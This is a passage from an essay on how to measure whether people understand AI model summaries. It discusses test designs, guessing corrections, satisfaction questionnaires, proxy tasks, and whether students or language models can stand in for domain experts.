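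A buyer might well think the first house more similar, because it is the same age and only slightly smaller. If the method shows her the older house, she may dismiss it as irrelevant, even though it is the better guide to what the model will do. She may find the first house persuasive if she sees that instead, but for reasons unrelated to the model.

Some participants in the study by Chen and colleagues suggested highlighting the features a case shares with the examples. That might help people see why the model treats two cases alike, but adding feature information has not worked well so far. In the house experiment, people who saw both examples and feature weights predicted the model no better than people who saw examples alone. Some participants found the combination overwhelming and looked at only one of the two charts.

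## How can a study measure what participants have understood?

The students in the stock-prediction study recognised a predictor's forecasts. Participants in the house experiment predicted a model's next classification, and QuickDraw's users said how well they thought they understood the network. Researchers treat all of these as measures of understanding, but a person can do well on any of them for the wrong reasons. The table gives an example question for each kind of test, about a predictor that repeats the last price with a little random noise.

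| Test | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | A share has risen by $2 a day, from $40 to $50. What will the model forecast for tomorrow? | About $50 |
| Counterfactual simulation | A share cost $40, $42 and $41 on the last three days, and the model forecasts about $41. Which one price would you change, and to what, to make it forecast about $50? | The latest, to about $50 |
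| Identification | A share jumps from $30 to $36 on Tuesday and stays there. Line A jumps on Tuesday, line B jumps on Wednesday, and line C climbs from Wednesday to Friday. Which is the model's forecast? | Line B |
| Open description | How does the model arrive at its forecast? | It repeats the last price, give or take a small random amount |
| Self-rating | From 1 to 5, how well do you understand how the model works? | None, since it asks for an opinion |

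### Predicting the output

In forward simulation, participants predict what the model will do with a new input. The question in the table works because people with different theories of the model will answer it differently. Someone who thinks the model continues trends will say $52, and someone who thinks it averages the last three prices will say $48. If the share had stayed at $50 all week, everyone would say $50 and the researchers would learn nothing. Because of the noise, researchers should accept a range of answers, perhaps $49 to $51.

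People can pass a forward test by saying what they themselves expect to happen instead of working out what the model would predict. A student who has never seen the model might guess that tomorrow's share price will be close to today's, and for most shares that guess would match the model's forecast. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* told participants to predict the model's answer instead of giving their own. Choosing cases where the two answers differ is safer. One such case is a share that has been rising steadily, which many people would expect to keep rising.

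Being able to see the explanation while answering can also affect people's scores. In the main experiment of *Rules or Weights?*, 340 people predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms. Some saw a decision tree (a branching chart of if-then rules), some saw weights, and some saw a mixture. They made 40 predictions, some with the explanation on screen and some from memory. With the tree on screen, people got 78.7 per cent right for mushrooms and 74.8 per cent for wines. From memory, they got 63.9 per cent right for both, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. People who saw weights did about as well from memory as with the weights on screen.

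A test with the tree in view therefore partly measured whether people could follow a chart. In the test from memory, participants saw the AI's real output after every prediction, so by the end they had seen 40 examples of its behaviour, whichever explanation they had. A study of example summaries should withhold such feedback during the test so that participants don't learn from the test itself.

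### Saying what would change the output

Counterfactual simulation can expose mistakes that a forward question misses. Someone who wrongly thinks the predictor averages the last three prices will still correctly forecast $41 after prices of $40, $42 and $41. But to get a forecast of $50, they would raise the latest price to $68, which brings the average to $50. Asking for the amount is important because someone with no idea how the model works might still guess that the latest price matters most.

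Participants in the wine and mushroom experiment also did 40 tasks of this kind, in which they changed one attribute to try to reverse the AI's classification. For wines, they succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time with weights and 26.8 per cent with rules. Some people in an earlier round of interviews had repeated a change they had made before. A computer model of participants' reasoning estimated that people given rules used this strategy in about 43 per cent of trials, even though it was the least successful.

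The low score for rules may not have been entirely the participants' fault, because the decision tree only approximated the AI. The tree agreed with the AI on 90 per cent of the cases in the test, but the two could disagree once a case was changed. A participant could then apply the tree perfectly and still get the task wrong. Real examples avoid this problem because they show what the AI did, although people may still generalise from them wrongly.

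Chance level is also harder to calculate for this kind of task. A participant can change any attribute by any amount, so there is no fixed number of options. To estimate chance level, researchers would need to simulate random changes or test people who had seen no explanation.

In another version of the test, the researchers change the input and participants predict the new output. In the language-model study, 28 people predicted the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Participants in such a test can simply repeat the model's original answer, which is correct whenever the change makes no difference. Without explanations, people got 82 per cent right when the researchers had changed a word such as "all" to "some", but only 36 per cent when they had reversed an assumption in the original question. The average score therefore depends heavily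 on the mix of questions. If equal numbers of changes did and did not alter the output, repeating the original answer would be no better than guessing.

### Picking out the model, and correcting for guesses

The difficulty of an identification task depends on its wrong answers. In the table's example, line A shows perfect forecasts, so it should attract anyone who concluded from the charts that the model was extremely accurate. Line C should attract anyone who thinks the model averages recent prices. Adding the same amount of noise to every line would stop people from choosing the right one just because it looks jittery.

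Some correct answers will still be guesses. Suppose a participant knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among three options on the rest. The expected share of correct answers, p, is then

p = k + (1 − k)/3,

which rearranges to

k = (p − 1/3) / (2/3).

This formula turns the stock-prediction study's scores of 0.77 and 0.68 into about 0.66 and 0.52. The gap between the groups grows from 9 points to about 14, but the uncertainty grows by the same factor of 1.5, so the evidence for a real difference is exactly as strong as before.

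The formula assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea. Someone who can rule out one absurd line and then guesses between the other two will score 50 per cent on average. The formula converts this to 25 per cent of answers known, although that person never knew which line was right. People who hold a false theory can do worse than chance, and the formula then gives a negative number, which cannot be a share of answers known.

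People who understand the model can also make careless mistakes. The simulation in *Rules or Weights?* assumed, based on earlier research, that people answer at random 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, someone who knew every answer would average about 97 per cent on a test with three options per question.

Guessing is a bigger problem for judging individuals than for judging groups. On four questions with three options each, a student who guesses has a 4 × (1/3)³ × (2/3), or 8/81, chance of getting exactly three right and a 1/81 chance of getting all four right. The chance of getting at least three right is therefore 9/81, or 11 per cent. If all 103 students had guessed, about 11 would have scored three or more. A score of three out of four is therefore weak evidence that a particular student understood the predictor.

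### Describing the model

Participants who give an open description have to produce an answer instead of choosing one, so guessing rarely helps them, but being vague can. "It finds patterns in past prices" is true of nearly every forecaster, and a generous rater might still give it some credit. Raters should give credit only for statements that would be false of some plausible alternative. "It reacts a day late" deserves credit because it would be false of a model that anticipates changes.

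Asking participants when the model will fail may get more precise answers. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) mentions an experiment by Mueller and colleagues in which participants gave reasons an AI system might go wrong. For the stock predictor, a good answer would be that it makes its largest errors when the price jumps.

Descriptions can also reveal things the researchers did not think to ask about. When Eini Porat and colleagues interviewed intensive-care clinicians about a heart-rate model, one clinician noticed that it seemed to favour the three most recent readings, which matched a setting inside the model. A multiple-choice test would have revealed this only if it had included a question about it.

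People may know more than they can put into words, so participants who score low on describing a model may still be able to predict its behavior. It is also hard to tell from a description whether participants have noticed the limits of what they saw, since most will not volunteer what they do not know.

### Knowing what an explanation leaves open

A person may understand everything in an explanation and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw four kinds of explanation for simple models that predicted the risk of disease. For each kind, they judged one statement that the explanation showed to be true or false and one that it left open, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

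| Explanation | Correct on what it settled |
|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes as two inputs vary | 85% |
| Bar chart of each input's overall importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The whole model, as an equation or a tree | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that the explanations neither confirmed nor ruled out. They did best with counterfactuals, but only 39 per cent of them correctly chose "cannot infer", and guessing would give 33 per cent. "Cannot infer" was the right answer for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average. For example, many people who saw the map concluded that its two inputs were the most important of the seven, which the map did not show.

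The people who misread the bar chart or the whole model were also more confident than those who recognised its limits. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to over-interpret, but their evidence is mixed. People found counterfactuals harder to understand than the map or bar chart, and recognised their limits more often. The whole model was also hard to understand, but people were not significantly better at recognising its limits.

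People can easily make the same mistake with example summaries, because they must go beyond the examples to learn anything general. A study of the stock predictor could ask whether its small wobbles come from changes in trading volume. Participants can't tell from the charts, because random noise and a hidden input would look the same. Someone who answers "yes" or "no" may understand the main pattern well but be too sure about the rest.

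### Asking people whether they understand

Questionnaires are easy to run, and many studies use one by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. It measures explanation satisfaction, which they define as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Participants say, for example, whether an explanation seems complete, has enough detail and lets them judge when to trust the system. The questionnaire in the stock-prediction study drew on this scale.

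Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 researchers and other specialists which of nine draft items were essential or useful, and dropped one item, about irrelevant details, which many found confusing. Answers to the remaining items were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1). Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30, a large but only marginally significant difference (p < 0.08). The bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details and false statements, so this was an easy test that does not show the scale can distinguish between two competent summaries.

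Hoffman and colleagues proposed measuring what users know separately from how satisfied they are with an explanation, and did not intend satisfaction to replace a test of knowledge. They only hypothesized that good, satisfying explanations lead to good knowledge of a system.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) found a case where the two differed. Its 189 participants chose the best ages for fictional Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. They practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group also got useful explanations, another got explanations with no new information, and a third got none. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

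People who had read the useful explanations chose ages significantly closer to the best ones than people who had read the empty ones (p = 0.0025), but the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. Compared with people who had no explanation, those with useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy (p = 0.04), but their average error was not significantly smaller (p = 0.07). The researchers took the best ages from an existing calculator, so the test in effect measured how well people could predict the calculator's output.

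Confidence can also rise without much improvement in accuracy, so a researcher who asks only about confidence may overestimate how much explanations help. In the language-model study, seeing explanations raised participants' average confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

Adding more rating questions may not help much, because people tend to answer them all the same way. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. A single underlying factor accounted for 74.1 per cent of the variation in the ratings, which suggests that people were mostly expressing general approval. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings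 of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) similarly found that, across 30 scenarios, ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust mostly rose and fell with overall satisfaction. When students in the stock-prediction study called the INSIGHTS summary more complete, they may mostly have meant that they liked it.

Ratings also depend on when participants give them. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after taking a test. The students in the stock-prediction study filled in their questionnaire after the identification task, so some may have been judging how well they had done on it. That could explain why the group with the higher score also found the task less demanding. Collecting ratings both before and after the test would show how much the test changed them.

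### When a prediction test and a real decision disagree

Even an objective test may not predict how an explanation will affect people's decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) investigated this with a simulated AI that judged whether the fat in a plate of food exceeded a certain percentage. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time. One type of explanation showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar. The other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Buçinca and colleagues treat this second type as an explanation by rules because people had to reason from general facts about ingredients.

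The first experiment used a proxy task. After exclusions, 183 people from Mechanical Turk looked at 24 plates, half with examples and half with ingredients, and predicted what the AI would decide. The screen showed the true fat content so that they would not need to know about nutrition.

In the second experiment, another 102 people made the real decision themselves, judging whether each plate exceeded the limit without knowing its true fat content. Eighteen had no AI help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendations, and 65 saw its recommendations with examples for half the plates and ingredients for the other half.

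| Measure | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Correct when the explanation contained a mistake | 40% | 41% |
| Preferred this format | 62% | 38% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred this format | 37% | 63% |

On the proxy task, the two formats looked equally good. In real decisions, people avoided following the AI's mistakes significantly more often with examples (p = 0.01). In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the four example pictures made the mistake easy to see. Explanations in general also helped. People got 46 per cent right alone, 68 per cent with recommendations and 74 per cent with recommendations and explanations.

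People predicting what the AI would do preferred and trusted examples more than ingredients. Those making decisions preferred and trusted ingredients more, even though ingredients left them more exposed to the AI's errors. Their ratings of how well they understood the AI's recommendations did not differ between the two formats. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

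They attribute the difference to effort. People had to study the AI's explanation to predict it properly, so they liked the format that required less thought. Someone making a decision can glance at a list of ingredients, assume that the AI is competent and accept its recommendation. A small follow-up was consistent with this account. When 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred examples, as in the proxy task, probably because talking through their reasoning made them pay closer attention.

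The accuracy results are less dramatic than the paper's title. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats in either experiment, so on that measure the proxy task led to the right conclusion. A difference appeared only when the AI was wrong, which happened about three times per format for each person, so the gap of 15 percentage points amounts to roughly half an extra correct answer per person. The experiments demanded different amounts of attention, but they also differed in that only the first showed people the true fat content.

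That detail also weakens the proxy task. A participant who ignored every explanation and always predicted that the AI would give the true answer would have been right at least 75 per cent of the time. The participants were right 64 per cent of the time. A test on which people do worse than this simple strategy is a poor measure of what they learned from either format. The equal scores may reflect this particular test more than proxy tasks in general.

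### What a proxy task can still show

Supporters of proxy tasks can reply that understanding differs from deciding well, and that a study of understanding should measure understanding. Shymanski and colleagues take this view. They wanted to help people understand, and they read Buçinca and colleagues' results as a reason to match the measure to the purpose. Buçinca and colleagues themselves describe proxy tasks as testing what people know about a system while they are actively attending to it.

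Decisions alone don't show whether people understood an explanation, which is a good reason to test comprehension separately in this way. People who make bad decisions with an explanation may have misunderstood it or never looked at it. A prediction test can separate these possibilities, which call for different remedies. People who make good decisions may have understood the explanation or worked out the answer for themselves, as many did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

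The objection about attention is also weaker for example summaries than for explanations shown beside a single prediction. A hospital manager who reads six charts to decide whether to buy a forecaster is trying to understand the forecaster. This makes her more like the students than like someone judging a plate of food, who can ignore the explanation. She may still skim, so a score from people who had to study the charts is best interpreted as a measure of what a careful reader could learn.

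A proxy task cannot show what the manager would do with her knowledge. She might understand that a blood-pressure model repeats the last reading and still buy it, because she does not realise that it will not warn of a sudden collapse. Only a test that includes the purchase decision, or something close to it, could show whether she would make this mistake.

### Using several measures together

Each test has its own shortcuts, so a participant who passes several tests is much less likely to have relied on a shortcut. Matching the texture of a line works for identification but doesn't answer a forward question. A participant may be able to answer an easy forward question using common sense about share prices, but not one about a share that has been rising steadily. A vague description can sound right even if the participant who wrote it can't say what would raise the forecast to $50.

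Researchers should order the tests so that none gives away the answers to a later one. Participants could study the summary, rate their understanding and describe the model before seeing anything else. They could then answer forward and counterfactual questions, without feedback. The identification task should be the last test, because its candidate lines show the model's output on new data and suggest rival theories. Participants could then rate their understanding again. Writing a description may help people learn, so every group should do it.

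Averaging all the measures into one score would hide informative disagreements between them. Students who can identify the predictor but not forecast its output have probably learned what the line looks like. Students who can forecast the output but not describe the predictor may have a working sense of the rule that they cannot express, or the forward questions may have been too easy. High ratings alongside low scores suggest that the summary gives a false sense of understanding.

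Researchers should still choose one main measure before collecting data, so that they cannot later emphasise whichever result looks best. For an example summary, a strong candidate is forward simulation on cases where plausible theories lead to different predictions, since it tests whether people can apply what they inferred to something new. If the summary is meant to support a choice, the same participants could also make that choice, such as deciding which of two forecasters should raise the alarm when a patient's blood pressure drops. The researchers could then check whether participants who understood the forecasters were more likely to choose well.

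## Who can stand in for domain experts?

Doctors and nurses would use a summary of a blood-pressure predictor, but students and online workers took most of the tests described so far. Unlike the intended users, these stand-ins may lack knowledge of the field, such as which falls in blood pressure are dangerous. They may also lack practice with the display, such as a chart that plots a forecast against what actually happened. And they may have no stake in the decision, since no patient is harmed if a student misjudges the model.

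People can have any of these without the others. An engineering student may read a forecast chart more easily than a nurse with twenty years' experience. Each gap affects results differently. Participants who cannot read the chart will learn little from any summary, so good and bad summaries will look alike. Those who do not know the field may see what a model does without seeing why it matters. The effect of having no stake is harder to predict. A student may skim because nothing depends on the answer, or may study six charts more patiently than a doctor halfway through a shift.

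### Students as semi-experts

Eini Porat and colleagues first wanted to verify that "human experts" could work out a model's qualitative behaviour from a summary. They then tested science and engineering students, who were meant to simulate semi-experts. The introduction to the charts probably taught the students to read them well enough, and their stake was the chance of a small bonus. Recruitment did not require them to know about finance.

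That may not have mattered much for this predictor, because people can see that one line follows another a day late without understanding interest rates. In the online game that Hasanhodzic and colleagues ran, finance professionals were hardly better than other people at telling real price charts from shuffled ones. Knowledge of finance could also have either helped or hindered participants. A trader might recognise the forecast at once, because repeating the last price is a standard benchmark, or might assume that a forecasting product must do something cleverer.

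The graduate students gained more from the INSIGHTS summary than the undergraduates did, and Eini Porat and colleagues see them as closer to the intended users. But a graduate degree in physics or biology doesn't make someone a financial expert, though it probably brings practice with charts. Expertise tends to be narrow. Ford and Keane cite research by Searston and Tangen in which fingerprint experts beat novices at matching fingerprints but did no better with upside-down faces.

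Eini Porat and colleagues also report no test of whether the summary made a bigger difference to graduates than to undergraduates. Such a difference would have been hard to establish with 103 people. If half of them were graduates, then going by the p-value for the overall comparison, INSIGHTS would have had to help graduates by roughly 20 percentage points more than it helped undergraduates for the difference to be statistically significant. The overall advantage of INSIGHTS over ProtoDash was only nine points.

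### What three clinicians noticed

Eini Porat and colleagues showed summaries to real experts, but interviewed them instead of testing them. Three intensive-care clinicians each saw three summaries of the output of a model that predicts heart rate. One summary came from INSIGHTS, one came from ProtoDash and one was made of random examples, and they were shown in random order. The charts included other vital signs, such as blood oxygen and breathing rate, to give some of the context that clinicians have on a ward.

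| Summary | What clinicians noticed about the model | What they thought of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| INSIGHTS | How it handled oscillations, trends and sudden events, and a possible bias towards recent readings | All but one were informative |
| ProtoDash | Mainly its caution and its handling of trends | Most were useful, but they overlapped |
| Random | Rarely anything | One or two were informative and the rest useless |

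The clinician who saw INSIGHTS first learned nothing more from the other two summaries, while those who started with ProtoDash or the random examples noticed much more once they reached INSIGHTS. If this improvement had come only from practice, the later summaries should have added something in every order. However, there were only three clinicians, so only one or two saw the summaries in each order.

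The clinicians felt that they understood the model's overall behaviour but needed more information about particular predictions, such as how much each input counted, to fully grasp its decisions. They thought that summaries could introduce staff to a model, and one said that they could help a hospital choose between models. In two interviews, clinicians suggested a use that a student would have been unlikely to think of, which was to apply the same method at shift changes to show incoming staff the most important episodes from each patient's last few hours.

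Other comments are less reassuring. The clinicians called the model good and trustworthy whichever summary they saw, including the random one, from which they learned almost nothing. They also described the model as conservative about sudden events. That is a serious fault on an intensive-care ward, so it is odd that they still trusted it. Nobody scored their observations against the model's actual behaviour, although the remark about recent readings matched one of its settings. The paper's first author, who had helped design INSIGHTS, summarised the interview notes, so wishful thinking may have affected how they were interpreted.

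The abstract's claim that domain experts prefer INSIGHTS is based on these three people. They all came from one of the relevant professions and gave only their impressions, while the paper's test scores came from people outside those professions. Asking the clinicians to identify the heart-rate model among three candidates would have taken a few more minutes. Three people's answers could not have settled much, but it would have been useful to know if all three had failed.

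### Examples from an unfamiliar field

Experts and lay people differ in many ways besides what they know, including age, pay and patience with experiments. Ford and Keane avoided this problem by giving the same people familiar and unfamiliar material. Their 96 participants, all native English speakers, judged a neural network's readings of handwritten numerals, both ordinary digits and numerals in Kannada, an Indian script. Participants first saw a typical, labelled picture of each numeral. They then judged 21 readings in each script, nine of them wrong, and saw three similar numerals from the training data beside each one.

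| | Familiar digits | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct readings that people recognised as correct | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Errors that people recognised as errors | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of the examples for correct readings (out of 5) | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of the examples for errors (out of 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds spent on a correct reading | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Seconds spent on an error | 15.4 | 15.4 |

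The percentages appear to leave out ratings at the middle of the scale. For example, 96 people made 1,152 judgments of correct Kannada readings, but Ford and Keane counted only 1,097. If they treated errors the same way, people who didn't choose the middle were more likely to call a Kannada error correct than to spot it.

Someone who reads English but not Kannada knows that a 2 can have a loop at the bottom, but that closing the upper part turns it into something else. If two Kannada numerals differ by a small stroke, the same person cannot tell whether the stroke is a quirk of handwriting or changes the number. Three similar examples would not be enough to decide, because the person does not know which similarities matter.

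Ford and Keane's experiment shows that people with examples in front of them can still miss most of a system's errors when they don't know the material. Participants nevertheless rated the examples slightly more helpful for errors in Kannada, the unfamiliar script, than for errors in their own digits. Ford and Keane also conclude that examples help people judge correct readings in an unfamiliar script, but their experiment cannot show this, because every participant saw examples throughout and might have done just as well, or better, without them.

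A study that used students in place of radiologists would probably have the same problem. The stock charts are different because they show the forecast and the true price together, so anyone can see how far apart they are. Heart-rate charts fall in between. A student can see that the forecast missed a sudden drop to zero, but a nurse might also see that the sensor had come loose and so not blame the model.

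Lay people may also be too generous. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan in which novices overestimated a system's accuracy even after seeing it make several mistakes, while experts who saw mistakes early trusted it less. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, ten newcomers to machine learning rated explanations more favourably than ten specialists did, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.082). The complaints about missing detail came from the specialists. They were experts in machine learning, not in the field the data came from, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the students in the stock-prediction study rated INSIGHTS more complete than ProtoDash, while the clinicians wanted more than any of the summaries gave them.

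### Teaching stand-ins what they lack

Researchers can sometimes teach participants the domain knowledge they lack. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to judge models that classified pictures. One task was to tell male monarch butterflies from females. They taught only the students how to do this (males have black spots on their hindwings and thinner veins), so the students were the experts. In another task, the models told two lung conditions apart on chest X-rays. The researchers taught neither group for this task, so the doctors were the experts.

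For each picture, participants saw which area had supposedly influenced the model. The area was either relevant, such as the spots on the wing, or plainly irrelevant. They also saw a faithfulness score, either very high or very low, for how accurately the explanation reflected the model's behaviour. They then said whether they would recommend the model, on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows how much each feature of the explanation changed their answers.

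| Who judged what | Relevant instead of irrelevant area | High instead of low faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Students taught about the butterflies | 1.50 and 1.05 | 0.50 and 0.05 |
| Doctors judging X-rays | 1.81 and 1.11 | 0.82 and 0.11 |
| Doctors not taught about the butterflies | −0.10 and 0.25 | 0.45 and 0.80 |
| Students judging X-rays | 0.23 and 0.00 | 0.32 and 0.09 |

In the middle column, the first number is for explanations with a high faithfulness score and the second is for those with a low one. In the last column, the first number is for relevant areas and the second is for irrelevant ones.

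The students who had just learned about butterflies judged models much as doctors did with X-rays. Both groups were far more willing to recommend a model when it relied on the right part of the image. In a third task, Han and colleagues taught both groups to tell monarchs from a similar species and found no significant differences between the groups. So a short lesson was enough to make students respond like experts on these tasks.

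Han and colleagues also conclude that lay people base their trust on the faithfulness score, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only one of the four relevant differences was significant (the 0.80), and students judging X-rays hardly reacted to the score. Their written comments do support the conclusion, though. One student used the score for the lungs because they could not tell whether the highlighted area was correct.

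The experiment measured trust in invented models rather than understanding of real ones, and its explanations were highlighted areas rather than examples. Han and colleagues also chose the butterflies because the difference was easy to teach. A researcher could teach students in a blood-pressure study the normal range and why sudden falls are urgent, but such a short lesson couldn't give them a clinician's memory of hundreds of patients.

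A study with untaught stand-ins would also have missed how the doctors judged explanations. They seem to have trusted the ones that agreed with what they knew, and they paid little attention to the faithfulness score, even though an explanation with a very low score reveals almost nothing about the model. A clinician could make the same mistake with a summary. If the model's forecast matches the one she would have made, she may conclude that its later forecasts will too. Students who have no opinion about the patient cannot make this mistake, so a study of them would not find it.

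### The older debate about students

Social scientists have argued for decades about using students as participants. In 1986, David Sears warned that social psychology based its view of human nature on a "narrow data base" of college students. Druckman and Kam (2009) defended the practice in *Students as Experimental Participants*, pointing out that experiments usually aim to find out what causes what, not to describe a population. Students limit what an experiment can show only if something about them changes the effect the researchers are measuring.

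An equation makes the condition clearer. Suppose that a participant's average score on a test is

score = a + bK + cT + dKT,

where K is 1 for experts and 0 for students, and T is 1 for people who see the INSIGHTS summary and 0 for people who see the ProtoDash summary. Among students, INSIGHTS raises the score by c. Among experts, it raises the score by c + d. If d is zero, an experiment on students gives the right answer for experts too, even if b is large and experts do much better overall.

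Suppose that c is 9 points, as in the stock-prediction study, and that experts score 15 points higher than students with either summary. If students scored 68 per cent with ProtoDash and 77 with INSIGHTS, experts would score 83 and 92, and INSIGHTS would keep its 9-point advantage. But if experts already scored 95 per cent with ProtoDash, INSIGHTS could add at most 5 points, so d would be −4 or lower. Testing more students would improve the estimate of c but provide no estimate of d.

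Druckman and Kam ran simulations and found relatively few situations in which using students as participants would cause a problem. They argue that critics should have to show why students would distort a particular result. That seems reasonable for the political experiments they have in mind, where the participants and the wider public are all voters of some kind. It is less persuasive when the product is for specialists. A researcher who designs a summary for intensive-care doctors presumably expects the doctors' knowledge to matter, and the numerals experiment gives a reason to think it can.

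Their other argument applies more widely. They distinguish mundane realism (how closely an experiment resembles ordinary life) from experimental realism (whether participants take it seriously). They think experimental realism matters more, because if people do not engage with the task, there is no result to generalise. On this view, a student who clicks through six charts without looking harms the study more than an attentive student who has never bought a share.

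Druckman and Kam also warn against worrying about participants while ignoring everything else about a study. In laboratory experiments, political messages often change people's opinions. Arceneaux and Johnson found that these effects were much smaller when participants could choose whether to receive the messages. The students in the stock-prediction study were a captive audience. A hospital manager who can close the document after the second chart may learn less than they did, however much she knows about medicine.

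### Students and professional programmers

Software engineering researchers have compared students with professionals. In *Are students representatives of professionals in software engineering experiments?*, Salman, Tosun Misirli and Juristo measured the quality of code from students and professionals who were using test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests for a piece of code before the code itself. Neither group did better, apart from minor differences, and Salman and colleagues concluded that students and professionals perform similarly when they apply a technology that is new to them. Höst and colleagues had earlier found only minor differences between graduate students' and project managers' judgments of what makes projects take longer.

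This is mildly encouraging for example summaries, which are new to nearly everyone. A cardiologist has probably never seen six charts chosen by an algorithm to represent a predictor, so she has no more practice at interpreting them than a student does. But she knows more about what the charts describe.

*Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello, 2025) compared 62 computer science undergraduates with 42 programmers at two multinational companies. Both groups fixed bugs in the same Pac-Man game. The students fixed a larger share of their bugs than the professionals did, but the conditions were far from equal.

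| | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Four bugs in 40 minutes | Six bugs in 45 minutes |
| Interruptions | None | Three messages asking about progress |
| Preparation | Two training sessions and several earlier experimental sessions | Their ordinary work |
| Reward | Two bonus points on a course mark | None |

The students had ten minutes per bug, while the professionals had seven and a half, and the students had practised this kind of task for weeks. Romano and colleagues acknowledge these differences and present the result as a prompt for discussion. It does not show that students are better programmers. The researchers interrupted the professionals to make the task more like real work, where programmers, like doctors, face time pressure and stress.

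These comparisons mostly concern b in the equation, the overall gap between experts and students. Whether students can stand in for experts depends more on d. Sjøberg (2018) makes this point in *The Price of Using Students*, a reply to researchers who complained that journals rejected their papers for using students. He agrees that using students is not reason enough to reject a paper. But skill is distributed differently among students and professionals, and earlier studies have found that skill can change how much a treatment helps.

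In *Empirical software engineering experts on the use of students and professionals*, Falessi, Juristo and colleagues report discussing the use of both groups as research participants with 65 researchers, then surveying 27 on how far they agreed with 14 statements. Falessi and colleagues conclude that no group of participants is better than another in absolute terms, and that researchers should say which part of the population their participants represent. The survey is evidence of what researchers think, not of how students behave, and many respondents disagreed with Falessi and colleagues about the drawbacks of using professionals. But the advice is sound, because a specific description helps readers judge what participants would be likely to miss. For example, "science students who can read a line chart and have not been asked about finance" is more useful than "semi-experts".

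### When a result should carry over

Basil, in *Student Samples in Research*, suggests that the suitability of student samples depends on what a study claims. They are likely to mislead when researchers use them to describe a whole population, and are safer for testing a mechanism that works the same way for everyone. So there is no reason to expect traders or clinicians to get 77 per cent of the answers right because students did. The difference between the two summaries is more likely to carry over. If INSIGHTS helps because it avoids showing the same surge twice, it should help anyone who can see a surge. The clinicians' complaint that ProtoDash's examples overlapped is weak evidence that repetition is a problem for domain experts too.

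A result from students is unlikely to hold for experts who would see something different in the same examples. Suppose one summary of a heart-rate model is full of sudden drops caused by loose sensors, and another shows slower changes that signal real deterioration. Students might learn more from the first because sudden drops are easy to see, while clinicians might dismiss most of it as noise. In that case, d would be large enough to reverse the result, and testing more students would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong summary.

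Results about satisfaction and trust should be the least likely to carry over from novices to experts, since the two groups seem to judge explanations by different standards. The same goes for results about decisions that people make under pressure. If a student calmly picks the better of two blood-pressure models, this shows that the summary contained enough information to make the choice, but not that a doctor on a night shift would use it.

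When students fail a task, the result may be more informative than when they succeed. If people who are comfortable with charts and have time to study them cannot tell that a model repeats its last reading, a busy clinician may well miss it too. This reasoning applies only to patterns that people can see without knowing the field. If students miss that a model mishandles patients on a particular drug, a doctor may still notice it from the same summary.

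Some professions are common enough that researchers do not need stand-ins. For *InterpretCC*, Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024) recruited 56 teachers through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. The teachers rated how useful, trustworthy and complete they found explanations of predictions about which students would pass an online course, so the study measured their preferences and not their understanding. Being a teacher also does not guarantee relevant experience, because a teacher may never have run a large online course.

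For rarer experts, the best plan may be to give the same test to many students and a few experts. A dozen clinicians are too few to estimate d precisely, but their answers can show whether experts find the questions trivial, read the charts unexpectedly or prefer the summary students learned least from. Researchers can then interview the experts to learn why, as they did for the heart-rate model.

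### Language models as participants

Researchers have begun to use language models as simulated participants because the models are cheaper than students and don't get tired. The language model reads an explanation and predicts what the explained model will do, as a person would in a forward-simulation test. However, it may make that prediction without using the explanation.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this with programs that sort text into categories, for example by naming a person's profession from a short biography. They chose test cases so that the program was right on about half of them. A language model that ignored the program and always gave the true answer would therefore match the program's output about half the time.

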